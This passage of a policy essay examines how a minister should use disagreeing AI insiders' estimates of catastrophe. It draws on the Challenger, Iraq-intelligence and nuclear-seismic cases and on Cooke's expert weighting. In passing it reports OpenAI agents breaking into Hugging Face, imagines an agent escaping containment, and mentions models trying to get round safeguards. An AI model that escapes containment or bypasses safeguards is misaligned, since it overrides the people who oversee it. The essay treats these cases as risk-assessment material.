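Some people doubt that a one-off event has a correct probability, since it either happens or doesn't. The algebra still works if the outcome, 0 or 1, replaces that probability, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) states the same identity in this form for yes-or-no events. The four insiders' root-mean-square error is 28.4 points if no catastrophe occurs and 80.7 points if one does.

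The public record probably over-represents extreme views, so the minister may want to give the highest and lowest estimates less weight. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the identity still holds with unequal weights. If she gives the insiders at 1% and 50% a weight of 0.1 each and the other two 0.4 each, the mean falls to 19.1% and the minimum error to about 13.2 points. The four must also be estimating the same event over the same period. If one of them means extinction and another means any very bad outcome, some of the spread comes from that difference rather than from error.

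Percentage points also understate disagreement about low probabilities, since 1% and 10% are only nine points apart but differ tenfold. With logarithms, the same calculation puts the typical error at a factor of at least about 4.4. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a disaster would probably care more about this figure.

The identity doesn't show that the mean is wrong, because the four errors may cancel out, making the mean exactly right even though none of the insiders is. It also doesn't show that every insider is wrong. If the correct figure is 10%, one insider is exactly right, but outsiders can't tell which one.

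Disagreement among insiders also doesn't show whether outsiders are more accurate. Suppose the correct figure is 25% and four outsiders all say 1%. They agree perfectly, so the minimum error implied by their disagreement is zero, yet each is wrong by 24 points, while the disagreeing insiders have a root-mean-square error of 18.9 points.

Some writers use the identity to argue that disagreement is good for a group. Rearranged, the identity shows that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared individual error minus the variance, and the social scientist Scott Page has inferred that a group with very diverse estimates will have a small error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects this inference because individual errors usually grow as estimates spread out. In one of its examples, the diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while the squared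 error becomes more than forty times as large. A minister should therefore not take disagreement among insiders as a sign that their average estimate is accurate. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives a more modest guarantee, that the squared error of the mean is never greater than the average squared error of the individuals.

If the minister can't tell which insiders are more reliable, her squared error will be no larger on average if she uses their mean than if she picks one of them at random. If the insiders all followed the equal weight view, they would move to that mean, 21.5%. Their typical error would fall, but their new consensus would contain nothing she couldn't have worked out from their original answers.

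### Three conclusions and the best replies

The most modest conclusion to draw from the insiders' disagreement is that **no single insider or lab deserves deference** on the chance of catastrophe. A minister who adopts one person's figure has picked one of several incompatible answers, and the identity shows that such answers are badly wrong on average. Elga gives a further reason, which would apply even if there were only one expert. He would normally adopt his weather forecaster's opinion, but if she became confident that it was going to rain eggplants, he would decide she was crazy. He thinks complete deference is right only in highly idealised cases, partly because nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers.

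The best reply is that outsiders may be able to identify some insiders as better than others. Hardwig suggested ranking the experts and following the best, which works well on some questions. For example, only OpenAI held the full records of how its agents behaved before they broke into Hugging Face. Its staff were therefore closer to eyewitnesses than to rival theorists on that subject, and an outsider could check whether they had been in a position to see what they described. Elga distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgment. In those terms, a minister can accept a lab's account of what its agents did without accepting its opinion of what that means for humanity. But none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence identifies a best insider on the probability of catastrophe, so the conclusion holds.

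A stronger conclusion is that insiders as a group have no authoritative estimate. If so, the argument for deferring to them fails because they have no shared judgment to adopt, however well informed each insider is.

Defenders of deference can answer that experts in respectable fields dispute magnitudes all the time. For decades climate scientists put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between about 1.5 and 4.5°C. They still agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet, that people were adding it and that the result would be harmful. A government that ignored them until they settled on a number would have been foolish. AI insiders also agree about a lot. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Hubinger and Samuel Marks of its competitor Anthropic have all written that reliably aligning much more capable systems is still an unsolved problem. Steven Adler wrote much the same after leaving OpenAI.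 Pachocki, Hubinger and Marks wrote this while working for companies that sell AI, which makes it more credible by Goldman's test of interests.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't justify deferring to the insiders' estimates. The climate scientists' range was threefold and rested on physics and records of past temperatures. The four invented estimates cover a fiftyfold range, and the real ones may cover more, since LeCun's is probably below 1%. There is also no record of superintelligence to test them against. The mean of the four, 21.5%, is a reasonable number for the minister to use if she needs one, but none of the four believes it, and it would change a lot if one more person with an estimate at either end joined the group. She can treat insiders as authorities on the state of alignment research but not on the probability of disaster.

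She can still learn something from the range of their estimates. An official who puts the risk at one in 100,000 disagrees with all four insiders, however much they disagree with each other, and he ought to be able to explain what they have missed.

The most sweeping conclusion is that **insiders know no more than anyone else**. Mizrahi comes close to saying this about experts in general in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. The programmers in METR's early trial are an example, since they used AI every day and were wrong about whether it sped them up.

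Disagreement among insiders can't establish that they know no more than outsiders. It shows that some insiders are wrong, but not how their accuracy compares with outsiders'. Outsiders disagree too, as the wide range of answers in February's poll of AI safety leaders showed. Testing whether insiders know more requires comparing the two groups' accuracy on the same questions. Rough comparisons are possible on the pace of AI, and there insiders have done better.

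Goldman also explains how people who disagree completely about a field's main question can still know much more than a novice. He separates a field's primary questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what leading researchers make of them. If two people give opposite answers to a primary question, at least one is largely wrong, so Goldman would not call that person an expert in the strong sense. But both can be experts in a weaker sense if they know the evidence thoroughly. For example, two insiders whose estimates of extinction risk differ by 49 percentage points can both tell a minister which safety tests the latest model failed.

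Eleven weeks of access at Anthropic changed most METR researchers' minds about the pace of progress, which is the clearest evidence that there is something to learn inside a lab.

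## How should governments use insiders' judgments when insiders disagree?

A minister who won't adopt any one insider's probability of catastrophe still has to decide what to do. In three American cases, involving the space shuttle, Iraq's weapons and earthquakes near nuclear power stations, people with full access to the evidence disagreed about a danger their government had to act on.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

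The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

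Engineers disagreed among themselves too. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, thought an engine would cause a mission to fail once in 10,000 flights. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said once in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100.

Feynman preferred to estimate the risk from the launch record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design errors and extra care, Feynman thought the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

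NASA officials also treated warning signs as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket by a third of its radius. Because a test seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The same kind of seal later failed on Challenger. An AI lab would repeat the mistake if one of its agents escaped containment without causing harm and the lab took this as proof that its containment works.

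The shuttle's record fit the engineers' estimate far better than the managers'. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding or sincerely believed their estimate. A government that had asked only NASA's leaders would have received the least accurate estimate in the organisation. Samuel Marks of Anthropic describes the reverse pattern at AI labs, with senior people more worried than junior ones, but a minister can only find out which pattern holds by asking both groups.

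After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency instead of to the shuttle's managers. The board that later investigated the loss of Columbia found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for their resources.

### The dissent on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In its opening paragraph, they judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked, and referred readers to a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau.

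According to a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, most agencies saw "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme, while the bureau considered the evidence "inadequate" to show that Iraq had a comprehensive one. The majority's main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme but thought the tubes were probably for something else. Anyone who counted only conclusions would have found one dissenter and missed that the best-qualified department rejected the main evidence.

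The government published an unclassified version that same month. It stated that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, though it acknowledged a dispute about the tubes. The White House released excerpts of the secret version only in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Australia had sent troops, and its Parliament later printed the excerpts with the words missing from the unclassified version underlined, so legislators could compare the two.

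Inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A presidential commission recounts in *Case Study* that the agencies had judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and acquired biological weapons. The bureau was therefore right to doubt the nuclear case, but it had recorded no similar dissent on chemical and biological weapons, which shows that an adviser who is right about one question can be wrong about another.

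Putting the dissent on record did not change the decision. VOA's *Rice Stands by Pre-War Assessment of Iraqi Nuclear Ambitions* (2004) reports that Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, acknowledged the debate over Iraq's aluminum tubes but said the president had relied on the whole body of evidence and on the agencies' "key judgment". The dissenters could not easily make their case to the public either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that several government analysts felt pressured not to speak publicly.

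Congress responded in 2004 with a law that put a single director over the intelligence agencies and called for regular analysis of alternative explanations. Since 2007, the agencies' written standards have required analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power stations east of the Rocky Mountains for the nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute did the same for the industry. Both teams asked experts how often the ground at each site would shake harder than a given amount. The teams ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and its average hazard was far higher at many sites.

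According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, a later study found that the gap came largely from how the teams had questioned their experts. Correcting for this cut the difference from orders of magnitude to small factors. The teams' use of ordinary means had also made the gap look larger, because the largest estimates dominate a mean when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. The two studies' medians were much closer. Livermore's revised figures were still systematically higher in the range that matters most for reactor safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*.

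Nobody knows which team was right, because this shaking might come once in 10,000 years, or less often. Power Magazine reported that a newer model that replaced both teams' models was expected to show a higher likelihood of strong shaking.

The regulator, the Energy Department and the industry's institute then paid for a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, to work out how to question experts who disagree. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describe its procedure. For the most contentious questions it works roughly as follows:

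1. A small team takes responsibility for the final result and chooses a panel that covers all the credible views.
2. The panel members study the same data and hear from advocates of each model, but act as judges of the models and not as advocates themselves.
3. They argue face to face, and the team identifies whether they disagree about data, theory or the values in a model. A member has understood a colleague's reasoning only when they can explain it back.
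4. Each member gives a personal estimate and says how uncertain it is.
5. Each then estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would say if it had seen the same evidence.
6. The team combines the answers into one distribution and documents its reasons, while independent reviewers follow the work throughout.

In the fifth step, panel members have to agree only that the final distribution fairly represents the range of informed opinion. They can still hold different views themselves. At one of the committee's workshops, experts still preferred different models after long discussion, but when they could spread weights across all the models, they chose very similar weights.

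This step also helps with outliers. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give his view a weight of 20%. If he accepts that only one seismologist in a hundred shares his view, the team can give it a weight of 1%. Under the committee's definition, an outlier must also lack solid data or reasoning, so the State Department's dissent on Iraq would not have counted as an outlier.

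A panel on AI could work the same way, and asking employees what their colleagues believe might draw out fears they would not admit to themselves. But the informed community is much harder to define for AI. Safety researchers and machine learning academics give very different answers about catastrophe, so whoever defines the community largely determines the result. The National Research Council's review of SSHAC treated the careful choice of experts as one of the most important factors.

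### Weighting experts by their test scores

SSHAC tries to create conditions in which a panel's members deserve equal weight, partly because a ranking of experts is awkward to defend to a regulator. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, set out in a 1991 book, instead weights experts based on their answers to test questions.

1. The analyst writes perhaps 10 to 20 questions from the experts' field. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
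2. On these and on the real questions, each expert gives three numbers: one they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst scores accuracy. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth falls below the lowest number 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time and above the highest number 5% of the time. She calculates how far the expert's actual shares, s, are from these expected shares, p:

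D = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

She compares 2 × N × D, where N is the number of questions, to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

4. She scores how informative the answers are, giving higher marks for narrower ranges.
5. She multiplies the two scores to get a weight, sets it to zero for anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
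6. She averages the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

Suppose an engineer and an executive at a lab each answer 20 test questions. The truth falls in the engineer's four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which are the expected counts, so her accuracy score is 1. It falls in the executive's ranges 3, 7, 7 and 3 times, so the truth is outside his 90% range on six questions instead of the expected two. His D is 0.154, so 2 × 20 × D is about 6.1 and his accuracy score is about 0.10.

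If his ranges are narrower and score 1.5 for information to her 1, her weight is 1 and his is about 0.16, or 86% and 14% of the total. If she puts the chance of some accident at 10% and he puts it at 2%, the weighted estimate is 8.9%, compared with a simple average of 6%.

AI labs could supply plenty of test questions, such as how long a task the next model will be able to complete or how often it will try to get round its safeguards. The questions would have to be about results nobody at the lab had seen yet. Good scores would justify more trust in an insider's forecasts of the next model, but they would be much weaker evidence that the insider is right about superintelligence, just as the State Department's bureau could be right about nuclear weapons and wrong about chemical ones.

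### Publishing dissent and letting assessors in

A government could ask each lab to publish all its staff's anonymous estimates on a set question, grouped by type of job. The Iraq estimate suggests that the public summary should also include dissents, and that staff should be able to object to a piece of evidence even if they accept the conclusion. Anthropic already did part of this when it published the minority answers in its poll on Claude Mythos Preview. Labs may stop polling their staff if the answers embarrass them, so a government may have to make polls compulsory.

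Even when insiders publish their opinions, outsiders still can't check the reasons behind them. Feynman learned the engineers' estimates by interviewing them, but only after the Challenger accident had killed seven people. METR's outside assessors had similar access during 11 weeks at Anthropic, without an accident prompting it. For the most complex questions, SSHAC wanted reviewers involved from the start, because a late review can find mistakes too late to fix them.

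Reviewers who get involved early risk losing their objectivity. The regulator had asked the National Research Council's panel to give feedback while SSHAC worked, and the panel worried about this risk. It agreed to limit its contact with SSHAC, meeting the committee three times in all and sending one member to observe other sessions. An assessor who works inside an AI lab for years would need similar rules.

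### A decision on which the spread doesn't matter

Sometimes a government can choose well without knowing which insider is right. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

cost of safeguard ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 1%. If it costs $15 billion, the threshold is 15%. Three insiders put the risk at 2%, 10% and 25%, and a fourth later puts it at 0.01%.

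| Insider's estimate | Expected loss avoided | Adopt at $1 billion? | Adopt at $15 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | No | No |
| 2% | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| 25% | $25 billion | Yes | Yes |

The first three insiders' estimates differ more than tenfold, so some of them must be badly wrong. But all three estimates justify the cheap safeguard, so the minister should adopt it without waiting for the insiders to agree.

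The disagreement matters a great deal for the expensive safeguard. The average of the three estimates is 12.3%, so with equal weights she should turn it down. If she gave the most worried insider 48% of the weight and split the rest equally, she should adopt it. Finding out who is right would be worth up to about $3.3 billion to her, because there is a one-in-three chance that the answer would lead her to buy a safeguard worth $10 billion more than it costs. She should spend money on assessors to settle this disagreement rather than the one about the cheap safeguard.

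The insider at 0.01% is the hardest to handle. Adding that estimate lowers the ordinary mean from 12.3% to 9.3% and the geometric mean from 7.9% to 1.5%. Both are still above 1%, so the official should still buy the cheap safeguard. If she used an ordinary weighted average, she would reject the safeguard only if she gave the sceptic more than about 92% of the weight. She should ask what the sceptic knows, because an unusual estimate with a good reason behind it could deserve a lot of weight, but the number alone doesn't justify doing nothing. If she required unanimity, any lab could block the safeguard by finding one unworried employee.

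The example assumes that insiders agree about how well the safeguard works, but they may not. Someone who puts the risk at 25% because alignment seems hopeless might think the safeguard would remove only 0.2% of that risk, making it worth $500 million, less than it costs. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might think it would halve the risk, making the safeguard worth $10 billion. A minister should therefore ask insiders about the particular measure as well as their p(doom), since those with the highest p(doom) may value the measure least.

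### What a state without a frontier lab gains

States without a frontier lab depend on what the labs and their host governments choose to share.

Published estimates and dissents are the cheapest help for a state deciding whether to commit itself to someone else's policy. They would show it how divided the insiders are before it decides. Australian legislators could not see the full extent of such divisions before the Iraq war. The state would still have no way to check whether the published estimates and dissents were complete.

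Structured elicitation offers more, provided the government can put its own scientists on the panel or among the reviewers. Under guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 2018, anyone running a SSHAC study must document it well enough for others to reproduce the analysis. A government that distrusts the result could then change an assumption and see how the result changes. The guidance also describes simpler studies with fewer people, which several small states could pay for together. But under the same guidance, new data can make any study obsolete, which is a serious drawback when AI models change every few months.

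Any government can use Cooke's method without access to a lab's records. It can write test questions about public releases and score the insiders who answer, or score forecasts that insiders have already made. Insiders have little reason to answer a small country's questions, though, so an international body would probably get more replies.

Independent assessors help if the government is allowed to send some of its own staff with them. Otherwise the government relies on an assessor instead of a lab. The assessor has fewer reasons to play down the danger but may have to accept redactions.

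A government outside the United States has the most control over measures that make sense across the whole range of insiders' estimates, because it can take many of them alone. Whichever insider is right, it can protect its hospitals and power grid from AI-assisted hacking and prepare for an engineered pathogen. But it can't secure a test environment in California without persuading the United States, and a documented range of estimates from a panel that included American experts would be a better argument than one resigning employee's warning.

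### Disagreement as an excuse

One objection is that studying a disagreement takes time, and people who oppose a rule can prolong a dispute to avoid the rule. The earthquake case gives this objection some support.

SSHAC deliberated for four years. In 1998 a draft trial of its procedure raised the estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee from 0.28 to 0.45 times the acceleration of gravity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this up as a safety issue in 2002. It dropped the issue the next year, after calculating that the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core had risen only from about 1 in 100,000 to 1.8 in 100,000. It opened a wider inquiry in 2005, but did not ask every US plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard until March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

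Each step had a defensible reason, and the regulator may have been right that the added risk was small. But AI could change drastically in 14 years. A government that commissions a panel on AI risk should announce at the start when the panel must report and what will happen if its members still disagree. It can adopt cheap safeguards in the meantime.

However, the default shouldn't always be to act. The government invaded Iraq while a serious dispute was unresolved, and the dissenters had the better case. It could still have invaded after more months of inspections, but it couldn't undo the invasion. By the same reasoning, a temporary limit on training a new model is usually a better default than letting the training go ahead, because the government can lift the limit later. Insiders who think a less careful rival would use those months to take the lead will say that the effects of a limit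 can't be reversed either, and the panel should also have to estimate how likely that is.
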